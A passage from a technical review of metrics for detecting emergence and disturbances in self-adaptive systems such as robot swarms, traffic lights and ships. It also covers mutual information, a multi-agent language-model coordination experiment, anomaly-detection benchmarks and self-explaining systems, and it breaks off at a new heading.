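where *b* is the number of possible values. Self-organisation is the opposite, *S* = 1 − *E*, and complexity is the balance between them, *C* = 4*E*(1 − *E*). The factor of 4 makes the highest possible complexity 1. An earlier paper, Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, had already described emergence and self-organisation as opposites.

The eight robots in four zones give the following values, with the even spread as the starting point for *M*:

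| Robots in each zone | Entropy | *M* (fall in entropy) | *E* | *S* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the robots gather, emergence rises from 0 to 2 bits by Mnif and Müller-Schloer's definition and falls from 1 to 0 by the definition of Fernández and colleagues. The two results are consistent because Mnif and Müller-Schloer's measure, *M*, is here twice *S*, which Fernández and colleagues call self-organisation.

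The difference would still be dangerous in a control room, because an alarm for high emergence detects clustering under one definition and dispersal under the other. In the swarm experiments by Mnif, Richter and colleagues, clusters were the unwanted behaviour, so an alarm with the wrong definition would have sounded when the robots were well spread out. Designers should therefore label a display with what it measures, such as "evenness of robots across zones", and mark which end of the scale is currently desirable, since robots should spread out to clean a floor but gather to lift a heavy crate together.

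More order isn't generally better, either. If forty cars are spread evenly over four stretches of road and then all end up in a traffic jam on one of them, *M* rises to 2 bits. The jam is order in the same sense as the robots' gathering.

Complexity is calculated entirely from *E*, so it adds no information, although it looks like a more neutral quantity. It also loses some of the information in *E*. Both *E* = 0.25 and *E* = 0.75 give a complexity of 0.75, so an operator who saw only complexity couldn't tell a nearly clustered swarm from a nearly even one.

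Fernández and colleagues tested their measures on random Boolean networks, in which each node is on or off and its next state depends on other nodes through randomly chosen rules. They averaged results over 1,000 networks of 100 nodes. When nodes had few connections, most hardly changed and *S* was high, while networks with many connections per node were chaotic and had high *E*. Complexity was highest at two to three connections per node, the range that earlier research had associated with a balance between stability and change. This shows that *C* can identify a known regime in a model, but not that a swarm or a town works best at *C* = 1.

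Their measures normally describe how one variable changes over time, whereas the table describes eight robots at one moment. The results differ if all eight robots patrol the four zones together, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. At any moment they are all in one zone, so the entropy across robots is 0. Each robot spends a quarter of its time in each zone, so measured over time, *E* is 1 and *S* is 0. Fernández and colleagues want *S* to be 1 for a process whose values are known in advance, as they are in this patrol. *S* is 0 here because the formula depends only on how often each zone occurs, not on the order.

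To fix this, they propose applying the measures at several scales. If the observer treats four consecutive steps as one symbol, the patrol becomes the same symbol repeated and *S* rises to 1, but someone has to try the right block length to find this.

*S* also doesn't show where order comes from. If the operator sends all robots to one zone by direct command, *S* is as high as if they had gathered by themselves. Fernández and colleagues accept this and compare *S* to temperature, which doesn't show whether a substance was heated from outside or by a chemical reaction within it. The source of order matters a great deal to an operator, and a log of the commands sent is probably the best evidence of it.

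### Testing whether one intersection affects another

None of these measures shows which subsystem is affecting which. Goller and Tomforde cite Rudolph and colleagues (2016), who quantify mutual influence with statistical measures of dependence. The general idea is to record one subsystem's settings alongside another's success and test whether the two are related.

Suppose intersection B switches between a short and a long green, and the operator records for 100 signal cycles whether the delay at its neighbour A was acceptable:

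| | Delay at A acceptable | Delay at A too long |
|---|---|---|
| Short green at B | 40 | 10 |
| Long green at B | 10 | 40 |

One suitable measure is *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. When B's setting is unknown, the delay at A is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit. Knowing the setting reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. If B had no bearing on A, the mutual information would be close to 0.

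A dependence between B's setting and A's delays doesn't show that B influences A. During the rush hour, B may choose a long green because traffic is heavy, and A may have long delays for the same reason. B's setting and A's delays would then be related even if no car drove from one intersection to the other. To rule this out, the observer can compare only cycles with similar traffic, or change B's setting deliberately and watch A. The observer also has to allow for the time cars take between the intersections, since B's green at 8:00 may not affect A until 8:02.

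An observer who looks at B alone will miss some of its influences on A. Suppose each intersection can turn green early or late, and a column of cars gets through A without stopping only if both make the same choice. If both choose at random, the cars get through half the time whether B is early or late, so the mutual information between B's choice and A's success is 0. Yet A's success depends entirely on whether the two choices match, so a test has to include A's setting as well.

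This also matters when A's controller learns from experience. If the delay is 20 seconds when the choices match and 60 when they don't, a controller that ignores B will find that both of its options average 40 seconds, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it treats B's choice as part of the situation, it can learn to match that choice and cut the delay to 20 seconds. Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner have worked on learning that takes mutual influences into account in this way.

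Including a neighbour B in A's rule table makes the table larger. If B has two options, A has to learn rules for twice as many situations, and ten such neighbours would multiply the number by 1,024. Testing for influence before learning begins is therefore useful, because it shows which neighbours are worth including. It also shows the operator which intersections affect which others, which helps when two of them keep making each other's queues grow and shrink.

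### Information that only the group contains

The early and late greens are a simple case of *synergy*, which is information that several sources provide only together. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose synergy as a test for emergence in any system. They complain that AI researchers often call the success of groups of models emergent without giving a testable definition. By their criterion, a system is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for its task.

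The method, *partial information decomposition*, splits what two sources *X*₁ and *X*₂ reveal about a target *Y* into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either source alone. For example, two working detectors on the same stretch of road both show whether it is full, so the second adds no information. For the two intersections that have to match, all the information is synergistic.

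This gives a different result again for the robots that patrol as a pack. Their order across zones is as high as it can be, but the position of one robot reveals the positions of all the others. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information, so the pack isn't emergent by their criterion. They also associate redundancy with robustness and synergy with fragility. If one of two redundant detectors fails, the other still works, but when the information is synergistic, knowing A's choice is useless without knowing B's.

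Ordinary mutual information provides only three equations for the decomposition's four parts, so analysts have to choose a definition for one of them. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which rest on partly incompatible requirements. The number of parts also grows so fast with the number of sources that a full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more. Analysts can limit themselves to pairs of sources, such as the 780 pairs among forty intersections, but they then miss any synergy that needs three or more sources.

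A quicker test asks whether a quantity that describes the whole system predicts its own future better than the parts do. With *V* for this quantity and *X*ₖ for the parts, the score is

Ψ = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ now; *V* next).

A positive score indicates synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because the sum counts shared information once for each part that carries it. If ten parts and *V* all carry the same single bit about the future, the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

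### Ten language models and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these tests to groups of ten agents, all copies of the language model GPT-4.1. In every round, each agent named a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know the other guesses or the size of the group.

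The task is harder when all agents react in the same way. Suppose ten agents must reach a total of 250 and each says 20. The total of 200 is too low, so they all say 30, and 300 is too high. The group can swing back and forth indefinitely, much like two intersections that keep overcorrecting for each other's queues. It succeeds if five agents stay at 20 while the other five go to 30. In 7,150 preliminary games with groups of 3 to 15, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

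The main experiment compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first contained only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl tested whether a score reflected coordination by recalculating it after scrambling the records. One method mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which preserved each agent's own behaviour but changed its timing relative to the others. If the score is as high after scrambling as before, it doesn't reflect coordination. Operators could use the same check in a town by shifting one intersection's record by half an hour.

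| | Rules only | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score Ψ above 0 | yes (*p* < 0.001) | yes (*p* < 0.001) | yes (*p* = 0.02) |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | no | no | yes |
| Stable differences between agents | least | more | most |
| Success rate | no significant difference between the three prompts | | |

All three sets of groups showed synergy on the quick test. The guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error only in groups told to think about others, so that instruction changed the kind of coordination. But a third agent added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair, so this was mostly alignment between pairs of agents. That alignment also fits the weaker result for Ψ in these groups, because shared information lowers Ψ.

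The link to performance is less firm. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (*p* = 0.014). Riedl takes this to mean that a group needs a common direction as well as different roles, as research on human teams also suggests. The evidence that the third prompt improved performance by raising synergy fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups succeeded, so the measures mainly detected a change in how the agents coordinated.

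One of Riedl's robustness checks is weaker than it looks, because it repeats the decomposition with a definition that tends to overestimate redundancy and therefore synergy. Synergy equals the joint information, minus the information each source provides alone, plus the redundancy. Riedl describes the resulting synergy estimates as more conservative, but the equations imply the opposite. The comparison with scrambled records limits the effect of this bias, because it uses the same definition for the real and scrambled records.

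Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1 and also showed signs of emergence. Some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning when the feedback didn't fit their own search strategy. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to escape the swings. These results come from a single game that suits the measures unusually well, and newer models have since surpassed the ones tested. Riedl also warns against reading synergy as a sign of sophisticated thought, since very simple systems can produce it.

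The agents in this game coordinated through the shared feedback without sending each other messages, so the metric of Tomforde and colleagues would have recorded nothing. An observer who sees only messages would also miss such coordination in a town, where intersections can respond to each other through the cars that pass between them.

However, runtime monitoring would need a conclusion about a single group, and the experiment gives little reason to expect one. In the comparison with scrambled records, only about 3.5% of the groups had a significant Ψ score, less than the 5% expected by chance. The strong evidence came from pooling hundreds of groups. Each game was short, and estimates from short records tend to overstate synergy, so Riedl reduced every guess to one of two values, high or low. An operator with one network can collect a longer record, but waiting for it delays any warning.

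## How well the metrics detect known disturbances

A metric is useful to an operator watching one town only if it shows a known event in a single record of that town's system. Goller tested nine metrics this way: the seven configuration metrics defined earlier, the entropy of the configurations, and the message-based measure of self-organisation by Tomforde and colleagues.

### Eight scenarios

| Scenario | Subsystems and observed setting | Event |
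|---|---|---|
| Flocking birds | 50 birds, direction of flight | A shot scatters nearby birds |
| Smart cameras | 10 cameras, viewing angle | An intruder turns five cameras |
| Road block | 14 signal lights, cars let through per step | The central intersection closes and later reopens |
| Rush hour | 94 signal lights, cars let through per step | 500 extra cars appear, on two occasions |
| Lokstedt | 54 signal lights, green time | A road closes for 15 minutes, three times |
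| Lokstedt, coordinated | The same lights, which also exchange messages | The same closures |
| Ships near Kiel | 74 ships, course | An accident closes the Kiel Canal |
| Game of Life | 2,500 cells, dead or alive | The number of live cells drops sharply, twice |

The simulated birds fly in roughly the same direction as their neighbours, stay close to them and avoid collisions. At step 500, a shot makes all birds within 50 units fly directly away from it for three steps. Goller also tried two weaker shots, with radii of 25 and 10 units, that each lasted one step.

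The camera scenario is an attack on one metric, configuration stability. Ten cameras guard a museum at night, follow anyone who walks past and otherwise avoid overlapping views where possible. The intruder knows the museum's software monitors configuration stability, so he turns one camera away from his path and moves four others slightly to make the changes cancel out in that metric.

The scenario closest to a real town is based on Lokstedt, a district of Hamburg. Goller used a professional traffic simulator to model ten intersections, with traffic volumes from 7 to 10 a.m. on 3 July 2008. The traffic lights ran Organic Traffic Control, the layered design that Prothmann had tested. At the start of each hour, one direction of a road closed, but cars could still pass in the opposite lane.

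The ship data contain the only real accident. At 4:37 a.m. on 30 November 2022, a ship hit a bridge over the Kiel Canal, and the authorities stopped all traffic. Goller compared the courses of nearby ships with those from the previous 24 hours. This scenario tests whether the metrics detect a change in a group's behaviour, but it doesn't involve a self-adaptive control mechanism, because human captains choose the courses.

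The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. It had no disturbance, so Goller treated two steep falls in the number of live cells as the events to detect.

### Reaction and isolation

Goller checked whether each metric *reacts* to an event and whether it *isolates* the event. A metric reacts if it shows a peak or a shift in its usual level that an observer can link to the event. It isolates the event if this change stands out from the rest of the record or from a reference record without the event. For example, a metric that jumps when a road closes, but jumps just as high at ten other times, can react to the closure without isolating it.

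The table shows how many scenarios each metric reacted in, followed by how well it isolated the events. "Part" means the metric isolated some of a scenario's events, and a dash means it did not apply.

| Metric | Reacted | Birds | Cameras | Road block | Rush hour | Lokstedt | Lokstedt, coord. | Ships | Game of Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5 of 8 | yes | yes | part | part | no | no | no | no |
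| Configuration stability | 8 of 8 | yes | no | yes | yes | part | part | yes | yes |
| Configuration variability | 7 of 8 | no | yes | part | yes | no | part | no | no |
| Configuration coherence | 5 of 8 | yes | no | part | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Adaptation coherence | 4 of 8 | yes | no | part | yes | no | no | no | part |
| Global parameter usage | 5 of 8 | yes | no | no | yes | part | no | no | no |
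| Average parameter usage | 6 of 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Configuration divergence | 6 of 8 | yes | yes | part | no | no | part | no | yes |
| Message-based divergence | 3 of 4 | yes | yes | – | – | – | no | – | yes |

Configuration stability did best. It reacted in all eight scenarios and isolated the events fully in five, partly in two and not at all in one. Global parameter usage did worst, fully isolating the events in two scenarios and failing in five. Of the 15 separate events across the eight scenarios, configuration stability isolated 12 and global parameter usage isolated five.

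The stability metric failed only on the camera attack. Its curve was the same with and without the attack until step 152, more than 30 steps after the attack had ended. Goller still counts the later difference as a reaction, which shows how lenient the first question is. Configuration variability jumped at step 112, two steps after the attack began. The intruder knew about the stability metric and fooled it, but four other metrics isolated the attack.

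The metrics that detected a disturbance also differed in how quickly they responded. After the shot, configuration coherence fell from about 0.93 to 0.54 within two steps, whereas stability took 18 steps to peak because it compares two time windows.

The height of a metric's peak does not reliably show how serious a disturbance is. In the first rush hour, 100 extra cars produced a stability peak about twice as high as 500 extra cars did. Other metrics, such as configuration variability, responded more strongly to more cars, and some did not detect the smallest rush hour. Goller concludes that one cannot generalize about how a disturbance's strength affects the metrics.

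### Warnings that came late

In Lokstedt without coordination, only stability and global parameter usage isolated any of the closures, and an operator would have received their warnings only after the road had reopened. Stability peaked at 7:16 and 9:18, one and three minutes after the reopenings. Global parameter usage showed only the ends of closures, several minutes late, and only when Goller compared it with a run without closures.

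No metric detected the closure at 8:00. The second stability peak, which corresponds to the third closure, reached 0.010, only slightly above the undisturbed run's maximum of 0.008. An alarm threshold would have to fall between those two values to catch that closure without causing a false alarm on a normal morning.

When the intersections coordinated their lights, the metrics missed the first closure but showed the other two while the road was still closed. Stability peaked at 8:10 and 9:09, and configuration divergence peaked a few minutes earlier each time. Warnings during a closure would be more useful than warnings after it, but Goller ran the coordinated network only with the closures, so the peaks can't be compared with a normal morning. The road was closed for 45 of the 180 minutes, so a peak at a random time would have had a one-in-four chance of falling within a closure.

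The first clear peaks in stability came at about 5:30, nearly an hour after the canal accident. Goller had expected a delay, since ships can't simply turn round in the canal and captains first had to decide whether to wait for it to reopen. Configuration coherence rose after a similar delay, but the rise stood out only in comparison with the previous day. In the tables, only these two metrics isolate the accident, although Goller writes in the summary of the scenario that four can identify it. One of the other two, global parameter usage, rose almost at once, but a single ship on a new course can cause such a rise.

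Six metrics also detected something at about 11 p.m., five and a half hours before the accident. Entropy fell from 3.3 to 3.0 bits, a bigger drop than the one after the accident. Goller knew of no incident that would explain the change. It may have been a false alarm or a real event that nobody recorded, and an operator on duty would have had to find out which.

### Too few messages and too many settings

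The message-based metric appears to have succeeded in three of four scenarios, but in those three it equals configuration divergence by construction, so they are not independent evidence. The simulated birds, cameras and cells exchanged no messages, and Goller assumed that each broadcasts its current configuration.

The metric failed its only real test, the coordinated network in Lokstedt. The intersections sent 629 messages in three hours, or about 3.5 per minute. With a one-minute window, the metric showed only whether any intersection was sending messages. With a half-hour window, it registered differences between messages, but it couldn't distinguish the negotiations at start-up from the first closure, and it showed nothing unusual for the second and third closures.

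Goller also tested a version of configuration stability that treats several settings jointly. In the road block scenario, it did not show the activity that the single-setting version showed after the intersection reopened. This supports Goller's advice to analyse settings separately or in small, sensible groups where possible.

### Weaknesses of the test design

Goller judged the peaks by eye, knowing when each event had happened. Someone who knows that a road closed at 9:00 will look for a peak shortly afterwards and may accept a small one. A stricter test would give the curves to people who don't know the times, or set a rule in advance for what counts as a peak. Goller later used an automatic peak detector, but for tracing the sources of events.

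The choice of parameters is a bigger problem. For the birds, the parameters came from the tuning method that inserts artificial changes into simulated data. In several other scenarios, Goller tried different values and kept those that showed the event clearly. The threshold *ε* for stability was 0.1 for the cameras, 1 for the birds and ships, and 20 for the rush hour, while the Game of Life needed values as low as 0.025. At *ε* = 1, the stability curve for the cameras was zero throughout. A town that installs the metric can't tune the threshold to events that haven't happened yet, so it should expect a lower success rate than 12 events out of 15.

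The ship scenario involved a similar choice. Goller first looked at the ships' speeds, found no sign of the accident and then presented the analysis of their courses. Speed limits leave large ships little room to change speed, which plausibly explains the difference. But an operator wouldn't have known beforehand whether to watch speed or course.

Some successes also relied on information that a live monitor lacks. Four metrics isolated the camera attack, but all except configuration variability had to be compared with an undisturbed run. Goller gave every ship a course for the whole 24 hours. Ships that had left kept their last course, and ships that had not yet arrived were assigned the first course they would later report, which a live monitor couldn't have known. This also turned the only system with changing membership into a fixed list of 74 ships, which avoids the difficulty that open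 systems pose for these metrics.

The tables contain no false-alarm rate. The isolation question does penalise noisy metrics. Configuration divergence, for example, failed in the rush hour scenario because it had another large spike near step 900. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how many misleading peaks a metric had, or how often it would raise false alarms in an ordinary month. Apart from the undisturbed runs, the evaluation includes little normal operation in which to count false alarms.

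### Rare changes and the case for combining metrics

The metrics performed worst in the Lokstedt and ship scenarios. Goller's discussion groups both as open systems, but by Goller's own classification only the ships form one, since Lokstedt has a fixed set of intersections in a changing environment. Goller attributes the poor results to configurations changing far less often in these two scenarios than in the closed systems, where they change at nearly every step. The metrics analyse changes, so they have little data when changes are rare.

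This fits the Lokstedt runs. The controllers updated their traffic statistics every five minutes, while the windows chosen for stability were two or three minutes long. Many windows would therefore contain no change. However, Lokstedt and the ships are also the only scenarios based on real-world data, so the poor results might have another cause, such as the irregularity of real traffic. Goller could separate the explanations by letting the lights in the invented road networks adapt only every twentieth step and checking whether detection gets worse.

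If Goller is right, the metrics work best on systems that adapt constantly, although drivers may well prefer traffic lights whose signal plans rarely change. Longer windows would include more changes but would also delay warnings, which already came too late in Lokstedt.

Goller proposes using several metrics together because each one fully isolated the events in at least two scenarios, but none did so in all of them. The camera attack is the best argument for combining them, since an intruder who can evade one metric may not be able to evade them all.

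Combining metrics doesn't help when all of them miss an event, as they did with the 8:00 closure in Lokstedt. Goller still concludes that the full set can identify a disturbance of any strength in these scenarios, given an appropriate definition of "disturbance". Goller leaves that definition to the user and suggests that 100 extra cars might count as heavier load rather than a disturbance. That is reasonable for a small rush hour, but the 8:00 closure was the same as the other two closures. No result can count against the claim if users can decide afterwards that a missed event was not a disturbance.

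More metrics can also produce more false alarms. If each of eight metrics gives a false alarm in 1% of hours, independently of the others, at least one will give a false alarm in 1 − 0.99⁸, or nearly 8%, of hours. Requiring several metrics to agree reduces this rate but misses events that only one metric detects.

Lange, Schweizer and colleagues (2025) divide the metrics for Organic Computing systems into those that measure adaptation and those that measure performance in a particular application. An operator would probably gain more from adding a performance metric, such as the average delay, than from a ninth measure based on the same configurations. Goller also recommends monitoring performance and the achievement of goals alongside the framework.

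### Comparison with other anomaly detectors

Researchers who test anomaly detectors on software usually report two figures that Goller's tables lack:

- recall = detected anomalies / all anomalies
- precision = correct alarms / all alarms

*Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), which deals with software made up of many small services, uses precision, recall and their harmonic mean, the F1-score. A detector with a recall of 80% and a precision of 40% has an F1-score of 0.53, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two.

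*How to spot outliers* (2026) explains why overall accuracy would be misleading. It tests a detector by inserting artificial anomalies, which make up about 1–3% of the test observations. A detector that never raised an alarm would therefore be right at least 97% of the time while missing every anomaly.

High precision is also hard to achieve when anomalies are rare. *Modeling Anomaly Detection in Cloud Services* (2025) examines how precision and recall affect a service's performance and cost, and assumes that 4% of cases are anomalies. Suppose the same share applies to a town that checks its lights every five minutes. Its detector catches 80% of anomalies and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal periods. Out of 1,000 periods, 40 would be abnormal, and the detector would catch 32 of them. It would also raise false alarms in 48 of the 960 normal periods, so its precision would be 32/80, or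 40%. The operator would get about 14 false alarms a day. If only 1% of periods were abnormal, precision would fall to about 14%.

*K^4* (2025), a detector for anomalies in log files, reports the false-alarm rate at the threshold where it catches 95% of anomalies, because too many false alarms can overwhelm operators. Goller could apply the same test by lowering the threshold for a peak until a metric catches nearly all of the 15 events, and then counting the other peaks. Standard scores can also overstate performance. *K^4* calculates precision and recall at the threshold that gives the best F1-score, and if that threshold comes from the test data, the figures have the same weakness as Goller's tuned parameters.

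*GRASP* (2026), a paper on detecting cyberattacks, argues that perfect precision is unrealistic for anomaly detection because normal behaviour that is new also looks anomalous. This applies especially to self-adaptive systems, which exist partly to find new behaviour. Prothmann's controller in Hamburg, for example, kept searching for new signal plans even in ordinary traffic.

These detectors work on software and its records, so their scores wouldn't show how well they could monitor traffic lights. But Goller compares the framework directly with one standard method, the *histogram-based outlier score*. For each subsystem, this method sorts recent settings into bins. It then divides the number of settings in the fullest bin by the number in the current setting's bin, and the natural logarithm of the result is the current setting's score. For example, if a camera points one way for 19 readings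 and then moves, the new angle scores ln 19, or about 2.9.

Goller used this method only to compare which subsystems to suspect once an event is known, so the comparison doesn't test which approach is better at noticing events. In the camera scenario, both approaches ranked the suspects in the same order, starting with the camera the intruder had turned furthest. For the birds and the road block, the lists differed but gave a human expert similar clues. Goller reasonably takes this as a sign that the framework is usable, but it is not evidence that the new metrics are better than a simple existing method.

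Monitoring can also start from explicit rules. *GRuM* (Vierhauser, Garmendia and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that generates monitoring software for drones and ground robots from a model of the properties engineers want to watch. For instance, operators of search-and-rescue drones can check that each drone stays within its permitted altitudes and out of no-fly zones. When a drone breaks such a rule, the operator knows what is wrong, whereas a peak in configuration stability shows only that many settings have changed. A similar rule in Lokstedt could have compared the traffic flow on each road with its usual value, although the closures might still have been hard to detect because cars could drive around them.

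Writing such rules takes the detailed knowledge of the system that Goller wanted to do without. A drone's flight controller alone can have more than 1,200 settings and sensor values, and somebody has to decide which of them matter. The rules also go out of date. For example, if drones that used to search for people start collecting water samples, light reflected from the water can cause dangerous changes in altitude, and engineers have to add a check for this.

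## From a warning signal to human intervention

A peak in one of the metrics is useful only if an operator notices it, and it doesn't show where in the town to look or what to do there. Goller found the peaks in the eight scenarios by eye but concedes that this would soon become unmanageable in a real system. Goller therefore adds an automatic alarm and a method for tracing it to particular subsystems.

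### An alarm triggered by several metrics

Goller's peak detector works on one metric at a time. It keeps a moving mean and standard deviation of recent readings and signals when a new reading lies too far from the mean. The user sets three parameters. The *lag* is the number of readings in the moving window, and the *threshold* is the number of standard deviations that counts as too far. The *influence*, from 0 to 1, is the weight a reading that triggered a signal gets when the detector updates the mean and standard deviation.

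Suppose configuration coherence in the town has averaged 0.50 over the last 30 readings, with a standard deviation of 0.02. At a threshold of 5, the detector signals if the next reading is below 0.40 or above 0.60. If coherence jumps to 0.70 and stays there, an influence of 1 ends the signal after one reading, because the first high value doubles the standard deviation and the second falls within the new limit. A lower influence keeps the signal on for longer. A slow drift may not trigger a signal, because the mean moves with it.

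Goller then combines the metrics into an alarm. The user selects metrics that suit the system, and the alarm goes off when at least a fixed number of them signal at once. In each of three trials, Goller used three metrics and looked for moments when all three signalled.

Choosing the metrics and parameters takes experiments with each system. For the cameras in the museum, the thresholds were 3, 4 and 25 standard deviations, depending on the metric.

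### Which subsystems to suspect

To trace an alarm, Goller gives every subsystem a score from 0 to 1 for each metric and adds up the scores:

| Metric | Score of a subsystem |
|---|---|
| Configuration stability | 1 if it is active, otherwise 0 |
| Configuration variability | 1 if its configuration has changed since the last step, otherwise 0 |
| Configuration coherence | its distance from the average configuration, divided by the largest such distance |
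| Adaptation coherence | the same, but 0 for subsystems that have not changed |
| Global parameter usage | 1 if it marks the upper or lower end of the range in use, otherwise 0 |
| Average parameter usage | the change in the range it uses, divided by the largest such change |

Entropy and the two divergences provide no scores for individual subsystems, because they pool the readings and nobody can work out how much each subsystem contributed. If a few subsystems have much higher total scores than the rest, the source is probably among them. If all the totals are similar, Goller assumes a global event, such as heavy snow in the town.

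The four lights from the earlier example show how this works. They start at 10, 30, 10 and 30 seconds, and then the first and third jump to 50. These two score 1 for variability and 1 for average parameter usage, while the others score 0 for both. All four score 1 for configuration coherence, because each is now 10 seconds from the average of 40. The totals are 3, 1, 3 and 1, so the ranking is correct even though configuration coherence did not help to separate the lights.

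The coherence score can also be misleading. It compares a traffic light with the others at the same moment, so a light that has had an unusually long green for years scores high even though it has not changed. And because several of the formulas divide by the largest value, at least one subsystem scores 1 even when all the changes are tiny.

### Three trials

| | Birds | Cameras | Road block |
|---|---|---|---|
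| Event | shot at step 500 | attack from step 110 to 120 | closure at step 250, reopening at step 400 |
| All three metrics signalled | steps 502–504, around 690–698, and 975–976 | step 111 | steps 258–259 |
| Highest totals | a different bird at each step | the camera that the intruder had turned furthest | mostly lights at a neighbouring intersection |

The camera trial worked best. The camera that the intruder had turned furthest scored 3.00, the maximum, and the next three scored about 1.68. The trial suited the method because the scores largely measure which camera has changed most, and the intruder's main target was also the camera that moved most.

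In the road-block trial, most of the traffic lights with high scores stood at an intersection next to the closed one, where traffic patterns had become unusual. Goller found nothing in the scores that identified the closed intersection. A repair crew sent to the top-ranked lights would have found them working, but would have been in the right part of the network.

No bird stayed in the top ten for all three steps after the shot. Goller could locate the shot only by plotting the high-scoring birds on a map and tracing their flight paths back to where most of the paths crossed. This requires position data and someone who knows that birds fly away from a shot.

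The trials contained four known events, including the road's reopening. The vote detected three of them and missed the reopening. In the bird trial, it also raised two alarms that did not follow the shot, and Goller set these aside because the time of the shot was known. An operator would have had to investigate all three alarms in that trial.

Goller compared these rankings with the histogram-based outlier score, which rates a setting by how rare it has recently been for that subsystem. In the three steps after the shot, the two methods' lists of the ten most suspicious birds shared four, one and three birds. Two random lists of ten from 50 birds would share two on average, so the lists hardly agreed. Goller could still trace both back to the shot, which suggests that finding the cause depended mostly on the map and the human reader.

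For the cameras, Goller reports an outlier score of 9.98 for the main target and 2.94 for the next three. But for a window of about 20 readings of one angle, the published formula can give at most about 3, or 4.4 with base-2 logarithms. The formula also ignores distance, so a camera that has turned slightly into a new bin should score as high as one that has turned right round. The agreement on the main suspect may therefore depend on a detail of the calculation that the thesis doesn't describe. In the road-block trial, the outlier score also drew attention to the neighbouring intersection, but it gave some weight to one lane at the closed intersection.

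### Explaining a decision

An operator can use a ranked list to see where to look, but not to find out why the lights changed. Goller expects people to accept unusual behaviour if they get an explanation. The commuter at the long red light, for example, would accept the wait on hearing about the ambulance. What counts as the cause depends on who is asking. For the commuter it is the accident three blocks ahead, and for the police it may be the driver's illness.

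*Self-explanation* means that a system generates such accounts itself. It can draw on its goals, its history or the causes of a decision.

A goal-based explanation relates an action to a requirement, for example "red to keep the route clear for an ambulance". Krasnovsky (2026), in *Emergence-as-Code as a Foundation for Reliable Self-Governance*, traces this idea to Bencomo and colleagues, who argued that people need emergent adaptive behaviour explained in terms of the requirements it satisfies. Welsh and colleagues later derived explanations from a goal model that the system maintains at runtime.

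To explain its past decisions, a system has to record how it reached them. Parra Ullauri (2022), in *Temporal Models for History-Aware Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems*, stores successive versions of a system's model of itself in a database that people can search by time. Engineers can use it after an incident or while the system is running. If storage is short, a filter keeps only events that match chosen patterns, but an investigator may later need an event that the filter discarded.

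Parra Ullauri also used the history to inform the operator before a change. In one simulation, a user who wanted to raise the priority of one of the system's quality goals received a written explanation before the system adapted. This would be useful in a town, where an operator about to give buses more weight would want to know what happened to the side streets last time.

Explaining a controller's decisions by their causes is hardest when its rules are in a neural network that nobody can read. One option is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. For a traffic light, it might be "with eight cars on the side street instead of fourteen, the main road would have kept its green". In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) compared four ways of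 generating such explanations for a simulated bike-sharing scheme, in which a neural network that had learned by trial and error moved bikes between five stations to prevent shortages.

Each method found an explanation for 99 of the 100 situations tested. The fastest needed more than half a day of training, then took less than a millisecond per explanation. However, 18% of the situations it produced were impossible, such as a station with more bikes than docks. The other three searched through simulated runs and produced only possible situations, but they took 35 to 191 seconds on average. They also need a simulator that engineers can reset to any past moment.

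These times matter because adaptive systems make many decisions. At the rate Prothmann measured in Hamburg, forty intersections would make 400 changes an hour. At 35 seconds per explanation, a single computer would need almost four hours to explain one hour of changes. It makes more sense to log every decision and generate an explanation only when an alarm sounds or somebody asks. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, describes a similar approach, in which each logged decision already serves as an explanation for experts. It proposes filtering the log to answer particular questions and leaves explanatory text for non-experts to future work.

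*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of rescue drones that uses templates to generate explanations for non-experts. Whenever a drone adapts, it reports an event, its response and a reason, and the software combines them into a sentence. For example, an operator might read that a drone reduced its altitude by 8 metres in misty weather because of limited visibility. The sentence is quick to read, but it can only be as accurate as the drone's data. Similarly, an intersection with a stuck detector would report that it had shortened a green light because the road was empty. The report would correctly give the system's reason for the change but misinform the operator about the traffic.

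There is some evidence that explanations help people. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) tested an interactive system that lets people edit an agent's recorded history and see how its behaviour changes. In a study with 14 participants, developers using the system found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations than with a baseline method. End users were tested on whether they could use the explanations, and improved by 25.1% in a driving task and 16.9% in a task from the computer game StarCraft II. The study was small, and neither task resembles supervising forty intersections while a queue is growing. Gajcin and colleagues evaluated their explanations without testing them on people, but they cite earlier controlled studies in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of an agent.

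### Five ways to intervene

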